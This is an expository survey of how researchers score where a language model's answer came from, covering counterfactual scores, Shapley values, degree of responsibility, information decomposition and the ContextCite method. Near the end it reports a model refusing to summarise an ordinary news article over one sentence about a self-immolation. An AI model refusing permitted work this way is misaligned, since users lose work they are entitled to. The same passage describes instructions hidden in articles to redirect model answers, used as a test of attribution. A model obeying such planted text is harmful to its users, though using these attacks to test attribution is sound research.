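# Graded and counterfactual scores for where a language model's answer came from

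## Source labels and graded scores

Source attribution for language models is the task of finding where an answer came from. A chatbot that states an airline's refund rule may have copied it from a web page supplied with the question, reproduced it from its training, or worked it out from other facts. Researchers and developers often record the result as a source label, a category such as "retrieved", "memorised" or "inferred". Others give each source a numerical score for how much the answer would change without it.

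### How a model produces an answer

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens.

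These probabilities depend on the model's weights and on its context. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts to make the model better at predicting a very large body of text. After training, the weights are fixed and the model no longer has access to that text. Its parametric knowledge is what it can still produce from the weights alone. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) distinguishes this from knowledge in the context, which is the text the model receives along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents that look relevant and adds them to the context, partly because parametric knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date.

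The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer, so researchers usually work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. A probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of −0.105, certainty has a log-probability of 0, and less likely answers have more negative values. Some methods instead use the logit, log(p/(1−p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of nine to one and a logit of 2.20. Logits are easier to fit with a simple linear formula because they can take any value, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits such a formula to logits to score parts of the context by removing them.

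### What the labels are for, and where they fit badly

People want a source label because it helps them decide how to fix a wrong answer. If the answer was "retrieved", someone should check the page. If it was "memorised", the fault lies in training, and if it was "inferred", the steps need checking. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, cite the case of Air Canada as motivation. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after the event, which no rule allowed, and the airline was liable for the error. They argue that the company could have checked the claim against its policy if it had known whether the answer came from its policy documents or from the model's weights.

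Brink and colleagues use two labels, contextual and parametric, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activations. It scores up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interpreting that score requires knowing how they obtained the correct labels. They first used three different prompts to test whether the model could supply a name without seeing the passage. If any prompt succeeded, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to rely on its weights. If all three failed, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. The classifier therefore never trains on a name that the model both knows and can read.

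Outside the laboratory that combination is common, since retrieval systems often search the same sources that went into training. Suppose the retrieved page states that Paris is the capital of France. The label "retrieved" is accurate because the answer is on the page, and "memorised" is also accurate because the model would have given the same answer without it. Choosing one label hides the other source. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that the text of the answer cannot show which source the model used, because reading and recall produce the same words. Their method compares the model's internal states with and without the page. Across nine models, it separated passages labelled as training data from other passages with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. They state that it does not certify which source any single answer used, because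 a page's presence in the training data shows only that recall was possible. The AUC also calls for caution because the passages they count as unseen date from after February 2018 and the models are several years newer than that, so some of those passages may have been in the training data.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) asked four models where their answers to simple factual questions came from. The models were told to follow a relevant document and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge. Asked for the capital of France, a model typically answers "Paris" whether the document states the fact or concerns something else. It then names the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. To test what this report depends on, the researchers edited the model's cache, the stored intermediate results for text it has already processed,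 after the answer and before the question about its source. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the report. Among runs that had started with the expected answer and report, copying in the cached question and answer from a run with a different type of document changed the report every time. The report therefore depends on a trace that the model formed while answering. The paper leaves open whether that trace records that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or both. This matters in the Paris case because the model typically gives the same answer without a supporting document, so the document's availability doesn't show that the model used it.

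The label "inferred" can be correct but incomplete. Suppose a retrieved page gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and the question is when the bridge turned fifty. The answer, 1981, is not on the page, so "retrieved" is at best half right. The answer may not have been in the training data, so "memorised" is doubtful too. "Inferred" correctly describes the last step but leaves out that the answer depends on the page. If the page had given 1932, the same calculation would have led to 1982.

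Existing labelling schemes handle such answers differently. *From Storage to Access* (2026) uses a second language model to judge short factual statements that the model under study has added to retrieved material. A statement counts as inferable from that material if it can follow from it, and otherwise as originating in the weights. This rule would assign the bridge's anniversary to the retrieved material, along with any derivable fact that the model already knew. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each sentence of an answer as Quotation, Compression or Inference and attaches the source sentences it draws on. It treats inference as one way of using a document, so an answer can be both retrieved and inferred.

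Memory and reasoning can also act together on a single answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, studied models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. (By "retrieval" they mean recall from the weights, the opposite of its meaning in retrieval-augmented generation.) They inserted a misleading hint into the reasoning, further trained the model to associate the question with a wrong answer, or did both. Each intervention alone changed some answers in every setting they tried. When the hint and the false memory pointed to the same wrong answer, more answers changed than under either intervention alone. The results show that "memorised" and "inferred" are not mutually exclusive, but the interventions were artificial and do not measure how much memory and reasoning each contributed to the original, correct answers.

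Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, distinguish five relations between context and parametric knowledge. The two may support each other by giving the same answer, complement each other when the answer needs both, or conflict, so that one prevails. The context may also be irrelevant, or the model may give some other answer although both sources agree. Islam et al. argue that earlier work modelled only conflict, as a choice between two options. They instead compute a contribution from 0 to 1 for each source at every step of the model's explanation. However, because the two contributions always add up to 1, they cannot show that each source would have been enough on its own, as in the Paris case.

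### Comparing with and without a source

Most graded scores rest on a counterfactual comparison between what happened and what would have happened if one thing had been different. For a source, the score compares the probability of the answer with the source present and with it missing. In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer about an obscure fact a probability of 0.9 with a retrieved page and 0.3 without it, so removing the page lowers the log-probability by 1.10. For a well-known answer such as "Paris", the probability might go from 0.99 to 0.97, a fall of only 0.02 in log-probability. A small fall means that the model hardly needed the page, even if the page was correct and relevant.

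An experimenter can make such a comparison in two ways. The first is to keep the model fixed and change its context, which only requires running the model again on the edited text. The result describes how the trained model depends on that piece of text. The second is to train another model without a given document, and the result describes what that document contributed to the weights. Neither method can replace the other, because removing the page about France from the context leaves the model's parametric knowledge of Paris unchanged and does not trace that knowledge to any training document. Retraining without one document, in turn, does not show whether the model used the page in its context.

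Scoring training documents can take far more computation than scoring the context, because scoring them exactly, one at a time, requires training a new model for each. Much of the research on training data looks for ways to avoid this. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show that researchers nevertheless use the same techniques for inputs and training data. They remove things and observe the change, use gradients (the rate at which the output or the error responds to a small change), or fit a linear formula that predicts the effect of removal. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists what a training-data score has to specify: the behaviour to explain, the items that may receive credit, and the measure of influence. A context score also needs all three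 to have a definite meaning.

### Causing a statement and supporting it

A counterfactual score measures what caused a statement, but people who ask for a source often want evidence that the statement is true. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Contributive attribution identifies what caused a model to produce a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies what supports the statement, for example a document that contains the same words, paraphrases them or logically implies them. Only contributive attribution depends on the model, since the same documents would corroborate the statement if a different model had produced it.

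Contributive and corroborative scores differ when a model misreads a passage. For example, a page might report that a museum closed its east wing in 2019, and a model might conclude that the museum closed in 2019. Deleting the page would probably remove the statement, so the page has a high contributive score. But the page does not support the statement, and a search for corroboration would find nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case of this kind to explain why they look for causes. A contributive method leads the user to the passage that the model misread, so the user can correct the error.

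Conversely, a citation can be correct even though the document had no part in producing the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a document that agrees. They call this post-rationalisation and found it in up to 57 per cent of the citations in their experiments. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

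Contributive attribution still requires a choice about what counts as a change in the answer. Worledge and colleagues, who apply the term only to training data, use the example of a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. Suppose that the model, retrained without one document, answers 3,475,000 metres. The meaning is the same, but the probability of the original wording may have fallen sharply. If so, a score based on probability would show an effect, while a score based on meaning would not. If the retrained model instead answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", both scores might show an effect, because the new answer no longer implies the old one.

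### The families of score

The scores fall into five families, which differ in what the experimenter changes or asks for:

- Context-ablation scores measure how an answer changes when the experimenter removes or replaces part of the context of a fixed model.
- Counterfactual memorisation measures how much better models predict a document when it was in their training data than when it was not, and counterfactual influence makes the same comparison on a different text.
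- Influence estimates approximate that effect without retraining, usually from gradients.
- Extraction tests measure how much of its training text a finished model can be made to reproduce.
- Closed-book tests ask a question with no supporting context and record whether, or how reliably, the model answers it correctly.

The last family shows how easily a measurement turns back into a label. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) counts a question as "known" to a model if the model answers it correctly without any documents. A model with 7 billion weights met this test on 18.5 per cent of the questions, and one with 360 million met it on 1.3 per cent. The test ignored details such as capitals and punctuation but otherwise required the expected wording, so a question answered correctly in other words could count as unknown. It also recorded only whether a single attempt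 was correct, which does not distinguish a fact the model nearly always gets right from one it happened to get right once.

Graded and counterfactual scores can at least describe the cases that the labels don't fit. For Paris, a report can include both a context-ablation score near zero and a successful closed-book test without choosing between them. For the bridge, an experimenter can measure how much the answer depends on the opening date, whatever the last step is called. But people wanted labels so they would know where to look when an answer is wrong. Scores help with that only if it is clear what each one measures and how large it has to be before anyone should act on it. Can scores serve this purpose for a user checking a single answer, or for an auditor who has to sign off on a system?

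## Theory: why contributions from several sources need not add up

When a retrieved page and the training data could each have led a model to a wrong answer, someone has to decide which to correct. Separate scores for the two sources help only if we know how the sources combine. Either source alone may be enough to produce the answer, or both may be needed, and one widely used score is the same in both cases.

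### Two sources and four probabilities

In an invented example, a user asks who designed a certain bridge. The context may or may not include a page that names the architect, and the training data may or may not include documents that name her. The model assigns some probability to the correct name in each of these four combinations. To measure all four probabilities, a researcher needs one model trained with the documents and one trained without them, and must ask each the question with and without the page.

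In the overlap case, either source is enough. Suppose the probability of the correct name is 0.05 with neither source, 0.90 with either one alone and 0.95 with both. In the joint-need case, the model needs both sources. Suppose the user asks who was mayor when the bridge opened, the page gives only the year, and the training documents list the mayors with their terms of office. The probability is again 0.05 with neither source and 0.95 with both, but only 0.10 with either one alone.

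| | Overlap, no training evidence | Overlap, training evidence | Joint need, no training evidence | Joint need, training evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page in context | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Page in context | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Let v(0) be the probability with neither source, v(C) with the context page alone, v(T) with the training evidence alone, and v(CT) with both. Three scores follow from these numbers:

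- Leave-one-out score of the page = v(CT) − v(T)
- Shapley value of the page = ½[v(C) − v(0)] + ½[v(CT) − v(T)]
- Interaction = v(CT) − v(C) − v(T) + v(0)

The leave-one-out score measures the loss from removing the page while keeping the other source. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average of what the page adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes after the other source. The interaction is the joint effect of the two sources minus the sum of their separate effects, so it is zero when the effects add up.

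In the overlap case, the page adds 0.85 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second. Its leave-one-out score is the second amount, 0.05, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.45. In the joint-need case, the page adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.85 if it comes second, so its leave-one-out score is 0.85 but its Shapley value is still 0.45. The training evidence has the same scores as the page in each case because the examples are symmetrical.

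| | Overlap | Joint need |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each source | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Sum of the two leave-one-out scores | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| Shapley value of each source | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sum of the two Shapley values | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Interaction | −0.80 | +0.80 |

The two sources together raise the probability by 0.90 in both cases. Shapley values always add up to this total, which makes them attractive for dividing the credit for an answer. Leave-one-out scores add up to 0.10 in the overlap case and 1.70 in the joint-need case. With two sources, the difference from the total is exactly the interaction, which is −0.80 for overlap and +0.80 for joint need. The Shapley value gives each source half of the interaction, so the sources can have the same Shapley values whether they overlap or are jointly needed.

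This difference affects how to fix a wrong answer. If the page and the training documents both name the wrong architect, correcting the page leaves the error in place because the weights still supply it, so both sources have to be dealt with. If the answer about the mayor is wrong because the page gives the wrong year, correcting the page is enough. A developer who knows only that each source has a Shapley value of 0.45 cannot tell which situation applies. Leave-one-out scores do separate the two cases, but when the sources overlap, a developer who sees two scores of 0.05 may conclude that neither source matters, although removing both would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. Researchers have measured this kind of redundancy by giving models the same evidence in several places.

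The Shapley value extends to any number of sources. With n sources, the value of source i is the sum, over every set S of the other sources, of

[|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in S come before source i. An exact calculation needs the probability of the answer for every possible set of sources, which means 4 sets for two sources and 1,024 for ten.

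### The interaction depends on the scale

Whether two contributions add up also depends on the scale. Suppose the probability of an answer is 0.01 with neither source, 0.10 with either one alone and 0.55 with both. The interaction in probability is 0.55 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.01 = +0.36, which looks like a strong case of joint need. The corresponding odds are 1 to 99, 1 to 9, 1 to 9 and 11 to 9, so each source multiplies the odds by 11 whether or not the other is present. In logits, which are the natural logarithms of the odds, each source adds 2.40 and the interaction is zero. In log-probability the interaction is −0.60, which looks like overlap.

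These results are all valid because the scales measure different things. Probability measures how often users would see the answer. With both sources, they would see it about 550 times in a thousand attempts, which is 360 more than the separate effects would predict. Logits are suited to testing whether the sources act like independent pieces of evidence, since independent evidence multiplies the odds. The choice of scale also affects how well a method fits. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit their linear formula to logits. A linear formula with no interaction term would match this example exactly if fitted to logits, but not if fitted to probabilities.

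The overlap and joint-need cases are less sensitive to the choice of scale. The interaction in the overlap case is −4.39 in logits and −2.84 in log-probability, and in the joint-need case it is +4.39 and +1.56, so each case keeps its sign on all three scales. One could devise a scale on which the effects in the overlap case add up, but it would have to treat the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 as equal to the rise from 0.05 to 0.90, which few people would find useful. A report of an interaction should name its scale, and a sign that changes between ordinary scales is weak evidence of either overlap or joint need.

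### What an audit of a finished model can measure

An auditor usually receives one model after its training has ended. The auditor can add the page to the context or remove it, but editing the context cannot remove the training evidence from the weights. The auditor can therefore measure only two of the four probabilities, v(T) and v(CT). These are 0.90 and 0.95 in the overlap case, and 0.10 and 0.95 in the joint-need case.

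These two numbers give the page's leave-one-out score. They do not give the interaction, which is the page's effect with the training evidence minus its effect without it:

Interaction = [v(CT) − v(T)] − [v(C) − v(0)].

The second bracket requires a model that never had the training evidence. Suppose an auditor finds that the answer has probability 0.90 without the page and 0.95 with it. These results are consistent with different values of v(0) and v(C), which the auditor has not measured. If v(0) = 0.05 and v(C) = 0.90, the interaction is −0.80 and the page would have been enough by itself. If v(0) = 0.05 and v(C) = 0.10, the interaction is zero, so the page adds 0.05 with or without the training evidence, and nearly all of the answer's probability comes from the weights.

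A large effect is also ambiguous. A rise from 0.10 without the page to 0.95 with it could be the joint-need case. But if a model without the training evidence gave the same two values, the interaction would be zero and the answer about the mayor would depend on the page alone, perhaps because the page gives his name as well as the year.

The two available numbers still limit the interaction's possible values. If the page would not have lowered the probability in a model without the training evidence, the second bracket lies between 0 and 1, so the interaction cannot exceed the page's leave-one-out score. A score of 0.05 therefore rules out strong joint need on the probability scale, but the interaction could still be anywhere from −0.95 to +0.05.

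The same gap affects the Shapley value. An auditor can compute Shapley values for passages in the context, because every combination of passages can be tested. Those values divide up what the passages add to one fixed set of weights, so the training evidence gets no share. Questions about invented facts, or about events after the model's training, can show what a passage does when the weights lack the answer. But they fill in the missing values only for other facts, so an auditor who uses them has to assume that the original fact would behave the same way. Researchers have measured the overlap between context and weights in experiments designed to do so.

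### Overdetermination and degree of responsibility

Philosophers call the overlap case overdetermination, meaning that an outcome has two or more causes, each of which would have been enough. This is a problem for the simplest counterfactual account of causation, which counts A as a cause of B only if B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate the problem with an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. The votes clearly caused the victory, but no single vote passes the test, because the candidate would have won without it.

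Their solution is to ask whether the outcome would depend on a cause if some other things had been different. In an 11–0 election, if five of the other ten voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and the remaining voter's vote would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, k is 5, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 for each voter on the winning side, so each has a degree of 1.

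The definition also applies to documents if the answer either appears or does not. If two documents each suffice for the answer, removing one makes the answer depend on the other, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. If ten documents each suffice, removing nine makes the answer depend on the tenth, so each has a degree of 1/10. If the answer needs two documents together, it already depends on both, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

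| Situation of the source | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two sufficient sources | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One of ten sufficient sources | 0 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| One of two sources that are both needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Degree of responsibility distinguishes a duplicate from an irrelevant document, which leave-one-out does not, and overlap from joint need, which the Shapley value does not. Chockler and Halpern also use it to describe how well a system tolerates faults. If any one of three components would suffice, each has a degree of 1/3 and the system survives the failure of any two. Similarly, an answer with ten documents, each sufficient on its own, survives the deletion of any nine. For someone trying to remove an error, k, the number of other documents to deal with, may be more useful than the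 fraction.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the score qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the definition of causation underlying the score with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which also recognises overdetermined causes but does not grade them. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. Each of ten duplicate documents passes, because a set containing only that document is sufficient, and removing the document would make it insufficient.

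Several choices are still matters of convention. One is what counts as a single source. Ten websites that carry the same agency report can be counted as ten sources with a degree of 1/10 each, or as one source with a degree of 1. Another is the probability threshold above which the model counts as having given the answer. In the overlap case, a threshold of 0.50 gives each source a degree of 1/2, because the probability stays above 0.50 until both are removed. A threshold of 0.92 gives each source a degree of 1, because removing either one lowers the probability to 0.90. A third choice is whether the sources should get equal shares. Chockler and Halpern allow each cause to have a weight, so two sufficient documents with weights of 3 and 1 would have degrees of 3/4 and 1/4, but the definition does not determine what the weights should be.

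The result can also depend on how much detail one includes when describing the process. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the description includes only who threw, Suzy's degree is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. That result depends on considering a situation in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy, whose aim is perfect, misses. If one rules that situation out as unreasonable, Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2.

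Language models raise the same problem. A model might copy the architect's name from the page without recalling it from its weights, which could also have supplied it. Its four probabilities could match those of a model that used both sources. Telling the two models apart requires evidence about their internal computation, and the degree of responsibility then depends on which internal steps the analyst includes.

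It isn't obvious that several sufficient causes should divide responsibility among them. Chockler and Halpern note that under a standard principle of American tort law, a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. An auditor could similarly hold that every document sufficient to produce a harmful answer needs full attention, however many other such documents there are.

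Uncertainty about the facts can produce the same fractions for a different reason. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what an agent knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. Ten documents could likewise each receive 1/10 because all of them suffice, or because exactly one contains the fact and the auditor doesn't know which. The auditor has to deal with all ten documents in the first case but only one in the second, so a fraction is hard to act on without knowing whether it reflects shared causation or ignorance.

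### Partial information decomposition

Information theory instead describes overlap and joint need as separate quantities. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Partial information decomposition, proposed by Williams and Beer (2010) in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divides the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts: the unique information from each source, the redundant information that either source provides, and the synergistic information available only from both together.

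*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains redundancy and synergy with two letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is redundant. If one is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither letter reveals the message on its own, and the information is synergistic. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) gives an example of unique information, in which the target consists of two independent bits and each source reveals a different one.

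For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the parts have to satisfy three equations:

- I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁
- I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Data can supply the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives only synergy minus redundancy. Williams and Beer construct a case in which this difference is zero although the sources provide half a bit of synergy and half a bit of redundancy. Averaging interactions over many answers can similarly hide a mixture. A test set with equal numbers of overlap and joint-need cases would have an average interaction of zero.

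A fourth condition is therefore needed, usually a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define it as the smallest amount of information that any source provides about an outcome of the target, averaged over all outcomes. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) points out that this definition gives one bit of redundancy when the target is a copy of two independent bits. The two sources provide the same amount of information, but about different parts of the target.

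One response was to require that, when the target is a copy of both sources, the redundancy equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero for independent bits. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that, with three or more sources, no definition can satisfy this requirement, the basic axioms of Williams and Beer, and the rule that no part may be negative. Researchers have since given up different requirements, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, with no consensus on which is best.

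The differences are large even in small examples. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, compare ten earlier proposals on a target that records two bits. The bits are never both 1, and the other three combinations are equally likely, so the total information is 1.585 bits. One proposal has no redundancy term, and the redundancy ranges from 0 to 0.918 bits under the others. Gottwald and Braun trace the disagreement to the assumption that a source's unique information is the same whether one observes that source before or after the other. They instead let a source's contribution depend on the order. This keeps distinctions that the Shapley value averages away, such as the bridge page adding 0.85 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second.

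The dispute covers the joint-need case. Without noise, this case is an AND gate, so the answer appears only if both sources are present. If each source is present half the time, independently of the other, each alone provides 0.311 bits of information about whether the answer appears, and the two together provide 0.811 bits. Griffith and Koch argued that the redundancy must be zero because independent sources have nothing in common. Two years later, Griffith and Ho wrote that researchers agreed only that the redundancy lies between 0 and 0.311 bits.

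Redundancy in this sense also does not match overlap in the bridge example. Suppose again that the page and the training evidence are each present independently half the time. In both the overlap case and the joint-need case, each source alone then provides 0.19 bits about whether the model gives the correct answer, and the two together provide 0.50. Exchanging "present" with "absent" and "correct" with "not correct" turns one case's table into the other's. Many definitions of redundancy do not depend on how a variable's values are named, so they must decompose the two cases identically. In the overlap case, synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.12 bits, because predicting a failure requires knowing that both sources are absent. The interaction formula separates the two cases because it treats presence and absence differently.

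Partial information decomposition also describes a distribution of cases, because mutual information is an average. Changing how often the sources occur changes the result even if the model stays the same. If the page and the training evidence always occur together, knowing whether one is present tells you whether the other is. Nearly every definition then counts all the information as redundant, even in the joint-need case, where the model needs both sources.

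*Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) and *Bits and Pieces* (2020) work with single outcomes. They decompose pointwise mutual information, which compares the probability of one outcome given a source with its overall probability, and is negative when the source makes the outcome less likely. The overall probability still depends on the distribution. In the overlap case, if each source is present independently half the time, a correct answer has a probability of 0.925 with the page and 0.70 overall, so the page provides 0.40 bits about that answer. If the page is present nine times out of ten, the overall probability rises to 0.88 and the page provides only 0.07 bits, although the model, the page and the answer are the same. An auditor who reports such a figure for one answer therefore has to state which collection of questions it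 refers to and how often each source occurs there.

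## Experiments that remove parts of the context

Computing exact Shapley values for a page of 98 sentences requires running the model on about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations of those sentences. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, can score all 98 sentences after 32 runs.

### How ContextCite computes a score

The method starts from an answer the model has already given. It splits the context into sentences and randomly deletes some, giving each sentence a 50% chance of staying. The model then reads the shortened context with the question, and the software records the probability of the exact original answer. The model does not write a new answer, so the result doesn't show what it would have said instead.

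The software scores a statement in a longer answer using the probability of that statement given the part of the answer before it. The same runs work for every statement, but this approach can miss the source of a statement that follows from an earlier one.

After converting each probability to a logit, the software fits a linear formula:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sentences, and vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the context and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. In an invented example, b is −2.5, the sentence that names a bridge's architect has a weight of 5, and all other weights are zero. The formula then predicts a logit of 2.5 with that sentence and −2.5 without it, or probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08. Adding a sentence with weight w multiplies the predicted odds of the answer by e^w.

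LASSO fits the weights by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty keeps a weight at exactly zero unless its sentence clearly improves the predictions. It also pulls the other weights towards zero, so they tend to understate the sentences' effects.

With enough runs and no penalty, a sentence's weight is its average effect over all subsets of the other sentences. For two sources, this average equals the Shapley value, so it too can give the same scores for overlap and joint need. If the two sources in the earlier overlap and joint-need cases were both sentences in the context, ContextCite would give each sentence a score of 2.94 in both cases. Leave-one-out scores in log-probability would be 0.05 for overlap and 2.25 for joint need.

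The ContextCite average and the Shapley value differ when there are more than two sources. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, while random halving rarely produces very small or very large subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried a fit with Shapley weighting, but it was worse at finding influential sentences, especially when they allowed only a few runs.

### Why 32 runs can be enough

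Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 weights and an intercept from 32 runs, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit equally well. LASSO can work if most of the weights are zero. To see whether they are, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. Few sentences were relevant in news summaries or in answers based on Wikipedia articles. In their example with 98 sentences, an answer about the weather in Antarctica depends mainly on two of them. Removing both lowers the logit by roughly the sum of their separate effects, so a linear formula describes this case well.

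Each run removes about half the sentences, so an important sentence is present in about 16 of the 32 runs, and the logit tends to be higher in those runs. An irrelevant sentence can replace it in the formula only if it is present in nearly the same runs. The chance that a given sentence is present in exactly the same runs is about one in four billion. Near matches are more likely, but they also become rare as the number of runs grows.

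According to statistical theory, the required number of runs is proportional to k log d, where k is the number of relevant sentences and d is the total number of sentences. Increasing d from 98 to 980 raises the required number by only about half, while doubling k doubles it. An answer that draws on twenty sentences may therefore need many more than 32 runs. Scores for individual words were also less accurate than scores for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because an answer depends on many words, or because words depend on one another too strongly for a linear formula.

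### Testing the scores by removing more text

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two tests. The top-k log-probability drop measures what happens when the k highest-scoring sentences are missing:

top-k drop = log p(answer with the full context) − log p(answer without the top k sentences)

A larger drop means the method found more influential sentences. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. For each of several random subsets of the context, the experimenter adds up the scores of the sentences that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the answer's actual probabilities given the same subsets. For example, if three sentences score 3, 2 and 0, the sums are 5 for the first two together and 3, 2 and 0 for each sentence alone. If the answer's probabilities for these subsets are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the two rankings match and the LDS is 1. *How Context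 Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still describes these two measures as existing tests of whether scores are faithful to the original response.

The main experiment tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In TyDi QA, the model answers a question from a whole Wikipedia article, which averages 166 sentences. In HotpotQA, it needs facts from several short documents to answer, and in CNN/DailyMail, it summarizes a news article. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with leave-one-out scores and three measures that need less computation: similarity of meaning, gradients, and attention weights, which control how strongly the model draws on each earlier token.

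With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all of these, and using up to 256 runs could improve it further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because it removes each sentence in turn and picks the one with the largest drop. Leave-one-out can do worse for larger k, since duplicate sentences may both receive scores near zero.

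ContextCite and both tests rely on deletion. A high LDS therefore shows that the scores predict the effect of deleting sentences at random, which is useful to a developer who wants to shorten a context, but it is weaker evidence about how the model used the full text. If a deletion makes a pronoun refer to the wrong person, the distortion affects both the scores and the test, and the two can still agree. Attention weights and gradients are at a disadvantage in such a test because they do not estimate the effect of deletion.

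Planted instructions provide a more independent check, since the experimenter knows where the cause should be. Cohen-Wang and colleagues changed the model's answers by hiding text in articles, and report that ContextCite ranked the hidden text first more than 95 per cent of the time. It did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. The rate was lower on Phi-3-mini, at 90 per cent for a set of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 per cent for a set of 22 optimised ones.

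One of the failures may have been a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the planted string. The model refused to discuss that sentence even without the string.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it to check its own answers or to answer again. It did better at both tasks than it did with the whole context. However, they did not compare these selections with equally short ones chosen by another method, so some of the gain may come from the shorter context.

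### Scores from different answers are not comparable

Neither test checks the size of the scores. Multiplying every score for an answer by ten would leave the top-k drop and the LDS unchanged, because both depend only on order. This matters when an auditor compares answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues print the highest scores for randomly chosen statements by Llama-3-8B, including these three:

| Statement | Highest scores | Factor by which the top source multiplies the odds |
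|---|---|---|
| A sentence from a news summary about a fraud inquiry | 34.3, 19.1, 18.4 | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| The musician who worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011 | 1.82, 1.79, 1.71 | 6.2 |
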